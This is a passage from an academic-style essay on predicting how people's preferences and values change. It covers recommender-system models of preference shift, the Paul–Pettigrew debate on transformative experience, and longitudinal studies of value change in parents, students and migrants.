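| Trained on true users, no penalty | 7.49 / 5.58 | −0.08 / 1.28 | −1.09 / 2.05 | 6.33 / 8.91 |
| Trained on true users, penalty | 5.28 / 5.42 | 6.21 / 5.57 | 4.57 / 3.88 | 16.05 / 14.87 |
| Trained in the model, no penalty | 6.40 / 6.49 | −1.24 / −0.80 | −1.83 / 1.48 | 3.36 / 7.17 |
| Trained in the model, penalty | 5.48 / 5.78 | 5.61 / 4.94 | 4.43 / 4.41 | 15.52 / 15.15 |

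Carroll and colleagues stress that the estimates keep the policies in the right order. The estimates rank both penalised policies above both unpenalised ones, but they swap the two penalised policies, whose true scores are close. The estimated scores are less reliable than the ranking. For the unpenalised policy trained inside the model, the estimated sum is 7.17 and the true sum is 3.36, so the estimate makes the worst policy in the table look more than twice as good as it is.

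Little of the 3.81 error arose because the policies were trained inside the learned model. Such training often causes errors, since it searches for whatever the model scores highly, and some things score highly only because the model is wrong about them. But nearly all of the error here is in the score by natural preferences, and the unpenalised policy was trained only for engagement, which the model predicted almost exactly. The penalised policy was trained for the whole sum, which the model slightly underestimated.

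A more likely cause is distance from the training data. The unpenalised policy pushes users steadily in one direction, which the semi-random recommenders behind the data would rarely have done. To score the policy by natural preferences, the model has to infer what each user was like before the push from choices made after it, then predict how their preferences would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues found that this kind of counterfactual estimate was generally the least accurate, and they suggest much the same reasons. So optimisation still matters, because it puts people in situations the data don't cover. Ruth faces the same kind of counterfactual when she tries to compare what she would value in five years with a child and without one, because a record of her life will only ever include one of the two.

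### One model recovering another

The "true" users in this experiment came from a second formal model, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021). In that economic theory, people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. The network's success therefore shows that one model can recover another from the choices it generates. Whether the network can learn how real people's preferences shift depends on whether people change in anything like the way the theory describes.

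In the theory, a person considers which worldview to hold next. She asks how much she would enjoy her future actions if she held it, and also how those actions look from where she stands now. Liu (2026), in *Persistent mixed worldviews in the theory of chosen preferences*, writes her assessment of a future action x as

(1 − λ) U(next worldview, x) + λ U(current worldview, x).

The weight λ measures how firmly a person holds to their present outlook. Bernheim and colleagues call a high λ low mindset flexibility. Carroll and colleagues gave their users a λ of 0.9 and made them expect future slates to contain more of whatever dominated their current feed. When a feed is full of one topic, liking that topic becomes convenient, and preferences tend to shift toward it.

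An example adapted from Liu shows how much can depend on λ. Ruth can tour, stay at home or teach, and she gives equal weight to a musician's worldview and a parent's. Under the musician's worldview, touring is worth 1, staying at home −3 and teaching 0. The parent's worldview swaps the values of touring and staying at home. With equal weights, touring and staying at home each come to −1, so she teaches. If she adopted the parent's worldview completely, she would stay at home and value it at 1, but she currently values that life at −1. She therefore values the change at (1 − λ) × 1 + λ × (−1) = 1 − 2λ, compared with 0 for continuing to teach. She converts in a single step if λ is below 0.5, but teaches for ever with a mixed outlook if it is above 0.5. This disproves a conjecture by Bernheim and colleagues that people with low flexibility end up with pure worldviews.

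Liu's next result is a problem for anyone trying to learn preference shifts from records. Suppose λ is above 0.5, the worldviews differ very slightly about the value of teaching, and each option has a single worldview that values it most. Ruth must then eventually reach a pure worldview, but the smaller the differences, the more likely she is to keep teaching throughout any given period. Ten years of identical choices could therefore come from a settled person or from one whose outlook will eventually become one-sided.

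The theory also fits Ruth badly in one respect, because it requires a person choosing between worldviews to know how each would value each action. If Paul is right about parenthood, Ruth doesn't know how the parent's worldview values staying at home, which is what she was hoping to find out.

There are other candidates for the rule of change. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, wrote formulas for effects that psychologists had already described. Under mere exposure, people come to like what they see often, and preferences move a fixed fraction γ of the way towards each item shown:

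uₜ₊₁ − uₜ = γ(vₜ − uₜ), where vₜ is the item.

Suppose Alice rates sport at −1 and, under the mere-exposure effect, each sports clip moves her rating a tenth of the way toward 1 (γ = 0.1). Her rating turns positive after seven clips. Under operant conditioning, her liking rises only if the clips are better than she expected, and falls if they are worse. Under hedonic adaptation, she drifts back to her own baseline whatever she watches. The same clips could therefore leave Alice liking sport more, less or about as much as before. Curmei and colleagues tested their formulas only in simulation and say that they need checking against real data.

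Carroll and colleagues' network doesn't depend on the theory of chosen preferences, so it could be trained on users who follow any of these rules. Good results across several rival rules would be better evidence that it can learn whichever rule people follow, but that evidence would still come from simulated users. *SimUSER (2025)* also relies on simulated users, in this case language models. Fifty of them scrolled through a service that recommended only action and horror films, and rated 500 random films after 5, 20 and 50 pages. Their ratings for the favoured genres tended to rise, particularly after page 20. This resembles the mere exposure effect, but the models may only be reproducing patterns of human behaviour described in their training data.

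### What the choice model assumes

Even with the right rule of change, the method depends on the assumed link between preferences and choices. Carroll and colleagues consider some such assumption nearly unavoidable, because without it there are too many unknowns. In the two-film example, if Ruth picks the concert film 69% of the time, she may prefer it by 0.2 and choose fairly consistently (β = 4), or prefer it by 0.8 and choose erratically (β = 1). If she later picks it only 55% of the time, she might have come to care less about music, or she might just be tired.

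Carroll and colleagues tested the method with a wrong choice model and found that it still worked reasonably well, though larger errors made the results worse. A wrong choice model also predicted held-out choices less accurately, so a designer could try several models and keep the one that predicts best. This helps only when the models predict different choices. They acknowledge that several beliefs about a user's preferences may imply the same choices, and those beliefs can't be distinguished with any amount of this kind of data. Their network still found good answers, which they attribute to the mathematical form they had given its estimates.

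A long-standing problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer goals from behaviour, is that infinitely many sets of goals can fit the same behaviour. Allowing goals to vary over time adds further possibilities. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning (2025)* reduces the possibilities with extra assumptions, for example that goals switch as rarely as possible. That assumption may suit a robot that changes tasks, but applied to a new parent, it would favour an explanation of sudden change over one of gradual change, regardless of which was true.

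Carroll and colleagues also concede that what they call preferences is a hidden quantity that explains behaviour in the moment and is not well suited to capturing what people want in the long term. A mother up at four in the morning with a baby may watch an hour of quiz shows. The method would record a growing preference for quiz shows, which would be right in a sense, but nobody would say she now cares about them for their own sake. Their simulated users also didn't have the option of picking nothing.

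### Real viewers and shoppers

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025; revised June 2026) is the closest counterpart on real data. It fits a model to data from two million Netflix users and about 7,000 titles. The model has a similar structure to the 2022 method. A network condenses a user's viewing history into a current preference state, and a choice model uses that state to calculate a probability for each title, with a bonus for titles that Netflix recommends.

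A randomised experiment tested the model by showing some users more of particular categories and others less. It measured how viewing shifted between titles, and the model's predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.86. This is far stronger evidence than a simulation can give, but it concerns how people respond to a different selection of titles, not whether the model can predict what they will like next year.

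Zielnicki and colleagues then used the model to predict what would happen under recommenders that Netflix doesn't use. Engagement would fall by 4% with the type of algorithm Netflix used a decade earlier, by 12% if everyone saw whatever was popular, and by 16% if recommendations were random. Carroll and colleagues also use a random recommender as their baseline for natural change, so a similar model could in principle estimate natural preference shifts for real people. Zielnicki and colleagues report how much people would watch and how varied it would be, but not what their tastes would become.

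In this model, people differ only in their viewing histories. If Ruth and a childless colleague had watched the same titles in the same order, the model would assign them the same preferences. The birth of Ruth's child could affect the model's predictions only after it had affected what she watched.

It is also unclear what the preference state represents. When someone watches three baking shows in a row, the first may have given her a taste for baking, or she may have had the taste all along. Economists call the first possibility state dependence and the second unobserved heterogeneity, and have worked on separating the two since the 1980s. Zielnicki and colleagues say they care more about modelling how preferences evolve than about making this distinction. That is reasonable for predicting tomorrow's viewing, but the distinction matters for predicting the effect of an experience, because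 only state dependence would mean that the experience changed her taste.

Studies of shopping treat state dependence as habit. In the model of Brunner, Heiss and Schmidt (2026), in *Dynamic Consumer Demand at Large Scale*, a product's utility is

α − η × price + ξ × δ,

where α is how much the shopper likes the product, η is how much she minds the price, and δ is 1 if she bought it last time and 0 if not. If two coffees cost the same, she likes them equally and ξ is 1, she will buy the same one again about 73% of the time. An analyst who left out ξ would conclude that she strongly prefers it. Brunner and colleagues found that including habit improved predictions considerably, though they too used simulated shoppers, with settings chosen to resemble real retail data.

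*When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead? (2026)* fits a habit model to each household separately, so tastes can differ between households. How much a household enjoys the sugar in its cereal depends on how much sugar it had last time. But the formula that combines current and past sugar stays fixed, so a household that has got used to sweet cereal still has the utility function it started with. *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past (2026)* estimates how strongly film viewers favour a genre given the weight of that genre in their past choices. The estimated preference for comedies is strong, with little uncertainty, for viewers whose past choices were about 83% comedies, but lower and much less certain for those at about 49%. The relation between past choices and current preference is the same at every date, and the paper leaves preferences that evolve over time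 as a future extension.

A cruder approach measures only how much behaviour changes. *MEMOIR (2026)* uses Amazon reviews to score users on how far the categories they review shift between periods, how much their average rating varies and how many items are new to them. It presents the results as evidence that evolving preferences are the norm. But a first-time parent who starts buying nappies would score highly on categories and novelty because she has a new need, even if her values haven't changed. The paper also defines its high-drift group as the top quarter of users, so the group would exist even if nobody changed much.

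### Changes that may not be changes of preference

A field experiment on a short-video platform shows how easily people can misread a usage log. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign of videos in which celebrities told people to go to bed. The platform boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and usage stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

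Luo and colleagues think that many users already had a taste for celebrity videos before the campaign. The recommender had underestimated that taste, so it rarely showed them such videos and the error went uncorrected. The campaign forced it to show some, people watched them, and the recommender updated its estimates. On this account, the lasting change was in those estimates rather than in people's tastes. Luo and colleagues support this explanation with evidence on how feeds changed afterwards and which users responded most. That evidence makes it unlikely that persuasion or novelty explains the whole effect, but some tastes may have changed as well.

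Carroll and colleagues' method partly guards against mistaking a change in the feed for a change in preferences, because it accounts for which items were on the slate. If someone watches more celebrity videos when her feed contains more of them, the method need not count that as a shift. But if the platform had hardly ever shown her celebrity videos before the campaign, no method could tell from its logs whether she would have liked them.

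Users may not know their own tastes either. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried (2026)* models consumers who discover their tastes by trying things, and argues that recommending what is already popular slows them down. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent (2026)* models someone whose behaviour changes because she is still learning how to get what she wants, and notes that earlier work on inferring goals from imperfect behaviour assumed that people behave in a fixed way. In both cases, choices change although the underlying preferences don't. Discovery and preference change are harder to separate in parenthood, because Paul claims that a new parent goes through both at the same time.

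*Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences (2026)* starts from the idea that past choices both reveal and alter preferences, and argues that preferences that evolve this way leave a recognisable pattern in choice data. This offers some hope of detecting preference shifts from records of choices, but the result holds within the paper's own model and has not yet been applied to real records.

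A simpler remedy would be to ask people repeatedly what they care about and compare their answers with what they do. *When Exposure Is Not Attention (2026)*, an audit of a news platform, had data close to what this requires: 1,583 profiles in which users could state their interests, and logs of what the platform recommended and what they clicked. But the platform stored only the current version of each profile. If a reader had changed her stated interest from concert reviews to schools after having a child, her profile would show schools, with no complete record of her earlier interests.

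## Can other people's experience fill in values one does not yet know?

Besides studying records of behaviour, Ruth could ask parents how much they have come to value having children. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that their answers would not let her choose rationally by considering, as most people do, what having a child would be like for her. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that she can treat the answers as evidence about herself and calculate as usual.

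### A utility that only experience reveals

Paul builds on a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows every scientific fact about colour, but when she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul adds that Mary cannot know beforehand whether red will delight or frighten her, or how intense the feeling will be, so she has no basis for assigning a utility to leaving the room.

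On this view, someone without children is in Mary's position. When Ruth first compared her options, she gave a 10 to having a child and keeping her post. If Paul is right, she had no basis for that number, and without it she could not calculate the expected utility of having a child. The objection applies equally to people who stay childless because they expect to dislike parenthood.

Ruth might try to rely on what she does know, such as the cost of childcare. Paul replies that the unknown part could be good or bad enough to outweigh everything else. The standard rules for choosing under ignorance don't help either. One of them, maximin, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Using it doesn't require probabilities, but it does require knowing how good or bad the outcomes are. A diner who has eaten both steak and bad fish can use it to order the steak, but a visitor to Australia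 who has never tasted Vegemite, or anything like it, can't use it to choose between Vegemite and marmalade.

### What the objection assumes about decision theory

Pettigrew points out that the objection depends on a deliberative reading of decision theory, on which a rational person must decide by working out expected utilities. On the evaluative reading, she only has to choose the option with the highest expected utility, whatever her reasons. Pettigrew imagines taking an umbrella because Mary Poppins would. If taking it maximises his expected utility, he is fully rational on the evaluative reading but not on the deliberative one.

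The objection also treats utilities as real psychological quantities that determine preferences. Some decision theorists hold instead that preferences come first and utilities only summarise them. On that view, Ruth could discover her utilities by noticing what she would choose.

Giving up either assumption protects decision theory, but it doesn't help Ruth decide which option to choose. She learns only that one of them would be rational if she happened to pick it.

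Villiger's survey *Transformative Experience* (2024), which shares its title with Paul's book, identifies two further assumptions. The first is that what an outcome is like to experience matters to the choice. Paul accepts that this was often untrue in the past, when people had children because they needed an heir or help on the farm. The second is that people have to find the value of an outcome by imagining themselves in it. Pettigrew rejects the second assumption in his proposal.

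### Treating one's own utilities as uncertain

Pettigrew notes that decision theory already handles uncertainty about the world, such as whether an adoption agency will accept an application. His fine-graining response treats uncertainty about one's own utilities in the same way. It divides the possibility "I become a parent" into finer ones, such as "I become a parent and value it at 10" and "I become a parent and value it at −4". The utility of each is known because it is part of the description. Ruth doesn't know which description is true, but she can give each one a probability based on what parents say and on statistics about them.

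Here is an invented example, which leaves Ruth's job aside. She values staying childless at 3. From talking to parents, she concludes that there is a 60% chance that she would value parenthood at 10 and a 40% chance that she would value it at −4. The expected utility of having a child is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−4) = 6 − 1.6 = 4.4.

This is more than 3, so she should have the child. The two options would be equally good if the chance of a 10 were 50%.

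Pettigrew's example has three groups of parents. One in ten value parenthood at 10, six in ten at 3, and three in ten at −12. The average value is −0.8, although 70% are glad to have children. So Ruth needs to ask how much parents value having children, as well as how many do.

Someone deciding whether to have a new experience does not need to ask others what it is like. Paul (2019) observes that someone can tell a woman she will be happier as a mother without giving her any knowledge of what being a mother will be like. Pettigrew can agree, because expected utility theory requires only the value of an outcome. The probabilities need not come only from testimony. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that a new experience usually resembles familiar ones in some ways, and that the partial knowledge this provides is often enough to set the probabilities.

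Paul anticipated a simpler version of this response, in which the visitor to Australia divides the outcomes into "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting". She answered that these words don't convey how intense the taste would be. Pettigrew uses numbers instead of words, which solves the problem only if Ruth understands what the numbers represent. When a parent calls her daughter the best thing that ever happened to her, Ruth still doesn't know where that falls on the scale where her own present life scores 3. Comparisons can help. Some of the parents in Pettigrew's example value parenthood above everything else, while others rank it below romantic love, close friendship or a successful career. Ruth knows how much she values her friends and her work, so she can use them as reference points, provided the parents value these things about as much as she does.

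Randell argues that the usual way of measuring utilities, by comparing outcomes with gambles, goes wrong when risk is part of what makes an experience valuable. Mountaineers value a climb partly for its dangers, so a climb without danger would be a different experience. Randell thinks the same is true of some transformative experiences. If parenthood is one of them, asking parents to compare it with gambles could give Ruth the wrong utilities.

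### Choosing for the sake of discovery

Paul proposes a different solution to the problem she raised, and Pettigrew calls it the revelation response. She would have people choose between discovering what an experience is like and avoiding that discovery. A person deciding whether to try durian would consider only whether she wants to find out how it tastes, regardless of whether she will enjoy it. Similarly, Ruth would ask whether she wants to discover what it is like to be a parent.

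Pettigrew replies that this redescription changes neither the outcomes nor what the person doesn't know about them, because the only way to discover what durian tastes like is to eat it. She now just ignores every consideration except the value of discovery. Pettigrew sees no better reason to do this than to ignore everything except the moral or aesthetic value of the outcomes. The person could also ignore only what the experience is like, since that is the only part she can't assess.

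Villiger reports a further complaint from other critics that if the unknown character of an experience can swamp all its other values, it can swamp the value of discovery too. The response also gives no guidance to someone choosing between two transformative experiences, such as having a child and emigrating, since each would be a discovery.

These criticisms succeed. Curiosity might be a good reason to try a durian, but Ruth will have to live for decades with what she discovers. The revelation response also does not help predict her values, because it lets her choose without estimating what she would come to value.

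### Would the choice still be her own?

Paul accepts that people can list the utilities they might have and assign them probabilities. As Pettigrew presents her reply, she objects to where the probabilities come from. Someone choosing between chocolate and strawberry ice cream remembers both and can imagine eating each, but Ruth's probabilities would come from facts about strangers. Paul thinks this would alienate Ruth from her decision and make it inauthentic, leaving her with "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality".

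Paul describes two women who let statistics decide whether they have a child. Sally has always thought that a child would make her happy, but she decides against having one because the statistics favour childlessness. Anne, who has always expected to be miserable as a mother, has a child because the statistics in her case favour parenthood. Paul finds both decisions bizarre because neither woman's own feelings about having a child play any part in them.

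Pettigrew answers by contrasting Ruth with someone who settles a moral question by deferring to the majority. Ruth consults other parents because their experience gives her evidence about her own utilities. The other person defers because she can't make up her mind or lacks the courage to follow her conscience, not because she takes the majority's view as evidence of what she herself thinks is right.

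This is a good answer to the cases of Sally and Anne. Fine-graining lets Sally take her longing into account. If people who longed for children tend to value them more once they have them, her longing should raise the probability she assigns to having children being of high utility for her. Her calculation would also use her own valuation of a childless life, which may be low.

But this answer does not meet Paul's standard of authenticity. As Villiger explains Paul's view, even someone who miraculously knew the right utility would choose inauthentically if she had not reached it by imagining the outcome. Evidence about other people, however accurate, could not meet that standard. Pettigrew has therefore shown that Ruth can learn about her utilities from others, but not that a choice made this way would be authentic in Paul's sense. Some philosophers reject that sense as too narrow, while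 Villiger thinks a person can satisfy it by combining testimony with reflection on her own past and present desires.

### Do statistics amount to knowledge?

The philosopher Sarah Moss has a different objection, that the evidence doesn't give Ruth knowledge. In her 2018 book *Probabilistic Knowledge*, she argues that people can know that something is likely, just as they can know that something is true. In a review of the book, also titled *Probabilistic Knowledge*, Easwaran (2018) gives the example of someone who knows that a restaurant is probably to the left without knowing that it is to the left.

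Someone can also assign the right probability without knowing that it is right. Pettigrew describes two people who are both 60% confident that a coin will land heads. One knows how the coin is weighted, while the other copied the figure from a reliable expert who made it up this time. Both have good reason for their confidence and the right figure, but only the first knows that heads is 60% likely.

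According to Moss, a probability gives someone a reason to act only if it amounts to knowledge, and statistics about a group often do not give knowledge about one of its members. About 0.7% of living people will die in the next year. Someone who meets Pettigrew, a 35-year-old man, cannot rule out that the rate is very different for men or for 35-year-olds, so on Moss's view they do not know that he has a 0.7% chance of dying. Ruth likewise cannot rule out that the 60% figure is wrong for parents like her. Moss thinks someone trying Vegemite can ignore such possibilities because little is at stake, but Ruth cannot.

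Moss uses the same idea to explain why crowd statistics are a poor basis for accusing someone. In Easwaran's summary, a person can know that a bird is yellow because 90% of birds with that call are yellow. But nobody can know that a man at a rodeo stole his seat merely because 90% of those attending did, since law or morality requires people to consider that he may be an exception. Nobody is accusing Ruth of anything, so the reason for caution in her case has to come from the high stakes.

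Moss would have Ruth consider every probability compatible with what she knows. Suppose she knows only that her chance of valuing parenthood at 10 is between 40% and 70%. The expected utility of having a child is then between 1.6 and 5.8, a range that includes the 3 for staying childless. Pettigrew describes two rules for such cases. A liberal rule permits any option that is best at one or more probabilities in the range, so Ruth may do either. A conservative rule permits only an option that is best at every probability in the range, so Ruth may do neither.

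One of Pettigrew's answers is that a doctor who knows only that a treatment works in 98% of trial cases faces the same difficulty, so Moss has not explained why transformative experiences would be special, as Paul claims. That matters for Paul's argument, but it doesn't improve Ruth's evidence.

He also argues that the real defect is a lack of justification. Suppose he sees one of two identical twins in a supermarket and decides it is Craig, although he knows he can't tell Craig from Charlie. Even if he is right, his belief is unjustified, because he knows of an alternative he can't rule out. Anyone who applies a bare statistic about all parents to herself makes the same mistake. This seems to strengthen the objection to fine-graining, because Moss's rule about knowledge is controversial, while most decision theorists agree that a fully rational choice requires justified probabilities.

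Pettigrew's solution is to include the uncertainty about other groups in the calculation. In his example, he is a moderately anxious person who thinks that anxious people value parenthood differently, but he has no figures for them. He assigns a probability to each set of figures they might have and uses these probabilities to adjust the figures for parents in general. Ruth could do the same if she suspects that people devoted to their careers are less likely to value parenthood at 10. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the rate for this group is 60%, as for everyone else, or only 30%. Her own probability is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, and the expected utility of having a child is 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × (−4) = 2.3, so she should now stay childless.

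Moss might reply that this still isn't knowledge, because Ruth may never have considered some of the relevant features. Pettigrew thinks this asks too much. By that standard, hardly anyone could know that rain is at least 50% likely, since few people know all the causes of rain. He also doubts that such knowledge is the right ideal. Someone with a justified belief that rain is at least 50% likely might get evidence that turns this belief into knowledge, or evidence that justifies believing rain is at least 90% likely without making that belief knowledge. Pettigrew thinks the second kind of evidence is at least as good.

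These answers rebut the demand for knowledge, but they leave a lot to Ruth's judgement. Her guess about people devoted to their careers reversed the advice, and it helps her only if she has good grounds for it. Pettigrew assumes that the corresponding guess in his example is justified. If several guesses are equally justified, he accepts that a person may act on any of them, which permits the same choices as the liberal rule. The evidence would then leave Ruth free to have a child or not.

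### Which other people?

Ruth's guess about career-minded people illustrates the reference-class problem. A reference class is the group whose statistics someone applies to an individual. Ruth belongs to many such groups, including women in their thirties, musicians and people unsure about having children, and each may have a different rate.

Narrower groups can match Ruth more closely, but they contain fewer people, which makes their estimates less precise. If a survey of 10,000 randomly chosen parents finds that 60% value parenthood at 10, the margin of error is about one percentage point. If 40 of them are orchestral musicians, and 60% of those also value it at 10, the true rate for musicians could easily be anywhere from 45% to 75%. Ruth should have a child only if her chance of valuing parenthood at 10 is above 50%, so the musicians' figure doesn't settle whether she should. A group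 that matched her in every respect would provide no data, because it would contain only Ruth, and she has no children.

Ruth therefore has to decide which features matter. Paul scorns people who claim to know that they have the right psychology for parenthood, because research that could tailor predictions to individuals was at an early stage when she wrote. She allows that later research might identify the relevant features, but she suspects that it will be of limited help, because people would need self-knowledge that they can't have before the experience. She doesn't argue for this suspicion. It is plausible for a feature such as how closely Ruth would bond with a baby, but much less so for her age, her income or how long she has wanted a child.

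Parents' reports may also be too favourable for someone as undecided as Ruth, because many parents chose to have children expecting to value them. She would learn more from people who hesitated as she does and then had a child. But even they cannot know from experience whether they are lucky in Paul's sense, which would mean that having a child was more valuable for them than staying childless would have been.

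The available statistics also may not measure the utility that parents assign to parenthood. The studies that Paul cites mostly concern life satisfaction and emotional well-being. An exhausted mother could score low on both and still value having her child above everything else.

### Other parents and a simulated Ruth

Paul describes an ideal reference class. If a person's perfect physical duplicate had a child and then told her what utility to give the experience, she could apply decision theory, although she still wouldn't know what parenthood was like. Paul sets this case aside as science fiction, but a faithful person simulation of Ruth would serve as such a duplicate.

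The real Ruth would receive the simulated Ruth's report as testimony, just as she receives other parents' reports. If relying on testimony makes a choice inauthentic, relying on the simulation does too. So Paul's point about authenticity, even if correct, is no reason to prefer a simulation to an explicit model. But Moss's objection favours simulation, because a faithful copy of Ruth would remove any doubt that the evidence comes from someone enough like her.

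Authenticity matters even less when the task is only prediction. Someone acting on Ruth's behalf needs to know what she would value, but does not need to have imagined being her. Third-person evidence may be enough, depending on how accurate it is in practice. It would have to cover more than parenthood, because Ruth also wants to know what she would think of the orchestra. Pettigrew's wider theory allows for this by giving each possible future a full set of utilities at each time. Testimony would then have to provide many more utilities and show which ones tend to change together.

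Whether a simulation would improve much on other people's evidence depends on why parents differ. If they differ mainly because of what they were like beforehand, Ruth could learn far more from a duplicate than from a survey. If they differ mostly by chance, the results of simulating Ruth would vary too, and a model based on the right group of parents might do nearly as well.

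## How well do predictions match people who have lived through the change?

People can sometimes predict their own enjoyment better from a stranger's report than from imagination. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues had women predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and profile and imagined the date. Others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him, and their predictions were off by about half as much. In a second experiment, people predicted how they would feel after a peer evaluated them. Their predictions were more accurate when they knew how someone else had felt after being evaluated than when they saw their own evaluation in advance. Most participants still believed the profile or the evaluation would be the better guide.

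This result supports the use of other people's evidence in Pettigrew's fine-graining response, but a speed date is much easier to predict than a change of values. Both women met the same man, while every family raises a different child. The outcome of the date was also known within minutes, before anything else could affect it. And the date did not change the standards by which the women judged it, as having a child can. A father who says that work matters "a lot" to him may mean less than he did before the birth, because the child has changed what he counts as "a lot".

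The experimenters arranged the dates, but most parents chose to have children. Suppose parents care less about their careers than childless people of the same age. Parenthood may have changed them, in which case Ruth could expect a similar change. But the difference may also come from self-selection: people who already cared less about their careers may have been more likely to have children. In that case, the comparison wouldn't show how Ruth would change. To separate self-selection from change, researchers have to measure the same people more than once, starting as early as they can.

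### Recruits, students and migrants

Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues (2014), in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, which Pettigrew cites, followed people who were starting police training or a university degree, or moving to a new country. Their questionnaires were based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten broad values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. The recruits and students rated each item as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The migrants read descriptions of people and rated how similar they were to each on a six-point scale. Bardi and colleagues then subtracted each person's average rating from their score for each value, so that the result showed how much the person prioritised that value over their others.

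Of 81 trainees in an English police force, 39 answered a questionnaire about their values both in the second week of training and nine months later, when they had experience of operational duties such as making arrests. If the job instils its own values, conformity and power should have become more important to them over that time and self-direction less. None of the ten average value scores changed significantly, and conformity fell slightly, by 0.17, though a small change could easily go undetected in a sample of 39. The recruits already valued conformity and power more, and self-direction less, in their second week than 912 Britons of the same age range. The national sample had answered a different questionnaire, which may account for some of this initial gap.

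The student study avoids that second weakness because everyone filled in the same survey. At the start of their degrees, 131 psychology students scored 0.46 higher than 65 business students on benevolence and 1.19 lower on power. Two years later, neither group had changed significantly on these values. Bardi and colleagues also surveyed applicants 8 to 11 months before they were due to start, and the gap in power was already 1.29, so the courses did not create it. Psychology students who were considering management by their third year had come to value power more, but the change in values could have led to the new plans just as easily as the reverse.

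Only the migrants changed on average in a way that resembled adaptation to their new lives. The 151 Poles in the sample were surveyed within three months of arriving in Britain, and again 9 and 18 months after the first survey. Their values became more like those of British people of a similar age. The difference between the two groups accounted for 31% of the variance in their value profiles at the first survey and 16% at the last. Bardi and colleagues label these effect sizes *d*, which normally means a difference in standard deviations, but recalculating them from the test statistics shows that they are shares of variance. They call the recruits' initial difference from the public, 0.15, small, but as a share of variance it is large by the usual conventions, so the evidence of self-selection is stronger than they suggest.

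The migrants came to value power more after moving to Britain, with their average rising by 0.34 over 18 months. National averages would have predicted a fall, since people in Britain value power less than people in Poland do. But the people who chose to emigrate valued power less than either population when they arrived, so adjusting towards the British level meant valuing it more. Some of the rise may not be adjustment, because unusually low scores tend to be higher on a second measurement, and the study did not follow a comparison group who stayed in Poland.

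Bardi and colleagues suggest that values change more when more of life changes at once. A police officer who values independence can still pursue it in a hobby, but a migrant has a new job, new friends and a new language. Three studies provide only weak evidence for this because they also differed in age group and questionnaire. *The structure of intraindividual value change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) provides better evidence. Within one study, participants whose lives had changed more also showed more change in their values.

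That paper also found that when one value becomes more important to someone, compatible values tend to rise slightly and conflicting ones tend to fall. Security conflicts with stimulation in Schwartz's scheme, so if Ruth came to care more about security, she would probably care less about novelty. A model that used this pattern would not have to predict each of her values separately.

### What happens to parents

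The measured shifts in people's general goals when they become parents are small. They would be expected to be large if Bardi and colleagues are right, because a first child changes a person's sleep, money, time and company. *Stability and change in major life goals during the transition to parenthood*, by Wehner and colleagues, compared 248 parents with 294 people who had partners but no children. It measured how important achievement, power, variation, affiliation, altruism and intimacy were to them at two points in time. Average importance hardly changed. People who cared more than others about a goal at first mostly still did later, and each person's own ordering of the goals stayed similar.

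Two studies found that women who became mothers already had different values beforehand. Women without children tended to care more about achievement and variation than mothers did, but *Mothers are less likely to endorse status related life goals* (Ellwood, 2021) reports that future mothers already cared less about status before their first child was born. *The valued child* (Moors, 2021) reports that in a German panel study, women who valued autonomy and economic independence, and did not identify with traditional family values, were less likely to become pregnant or give birth. A survey that only compared mothers with childless women would therefore exaggerate the effect of motherhood. It would be especially misleading for Ruth, whose commitment to her work makes her unlike the average future mother.

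Other findings point to some change. *Value change in men and women entering parenthood* (2018) reported that new mothers' priorities shifted towards conservation values (security, conformity and tradition in Schwartz's scheme). But few researchers have measured values around a birth. McHugh's doctoral thesis on first-time mothers, *Value Fulfilment, Value Change and Well-Being during Pregnancy and Postpartum*, noted little or no earlier research on value change in pregnancy and after the birth.

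Attitudes to more specific matters can depend on the family as well as the person. *A longitudinal dyadic analysis of gender ideology during the transition into parenthood* used data on British couples from 1991 to 2020. Wives moved towards more traditional views of gender roles when they became parents, and moved further if their husbands held traditional views and earned more than they did. A model of Ruth that left out her partner would omit part of what shapes her later views.

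Common sense can also get the direction of change wrong. *Does the birth of a child change parents' environmental concerns?*, from the University of Oldenburg, describes research by Zoch and Kapelle in which parents became slightly less concerned about the environment around the time of the birth. Many people expect the opposite, because parents want their children to have a secure future. Parents returned to their earlier level of concern only when the child reached school age. The German science news service idw adds that fathers' environmental concern fell slightly while mothers' rose slightly, with the reverse pattern for climate protection. An average over both sexes would hide some of these changes.

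Paul could still be right about parenthood. The questionnaires ask about broad goals, and a mother may rate intimacy as highly as before even though she would now give up the orchestra for her child. Dietrich and List could describe her as having the same weighing relation and a new reason to apply it to. Her ranking of the lives open to her would have reversed without changing her scores. The stability of general goals is therefore weak evidence that Ruth's choices would stay the same, and it cannot give her the utility she is missing.

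### Right about the group, wrong about the person

A model can correctly predict a group's average shift and still be badly wrong about one member. For example, the importance migrants gave to power rose by 0.34 on average, but individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.82, calculated from the spread of scores at the first and last surveys and the correlation of 0.63 between them. If the changes followed a bell curve, roughly a third of the migrants came to value power less.

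Suppose a model used each migrant's first score and the average pattern of change to predict the final score. Its typical error would be

σ√(1 − r²) = 0.82 × √(1 − 0.63²) ≈ 0.64,

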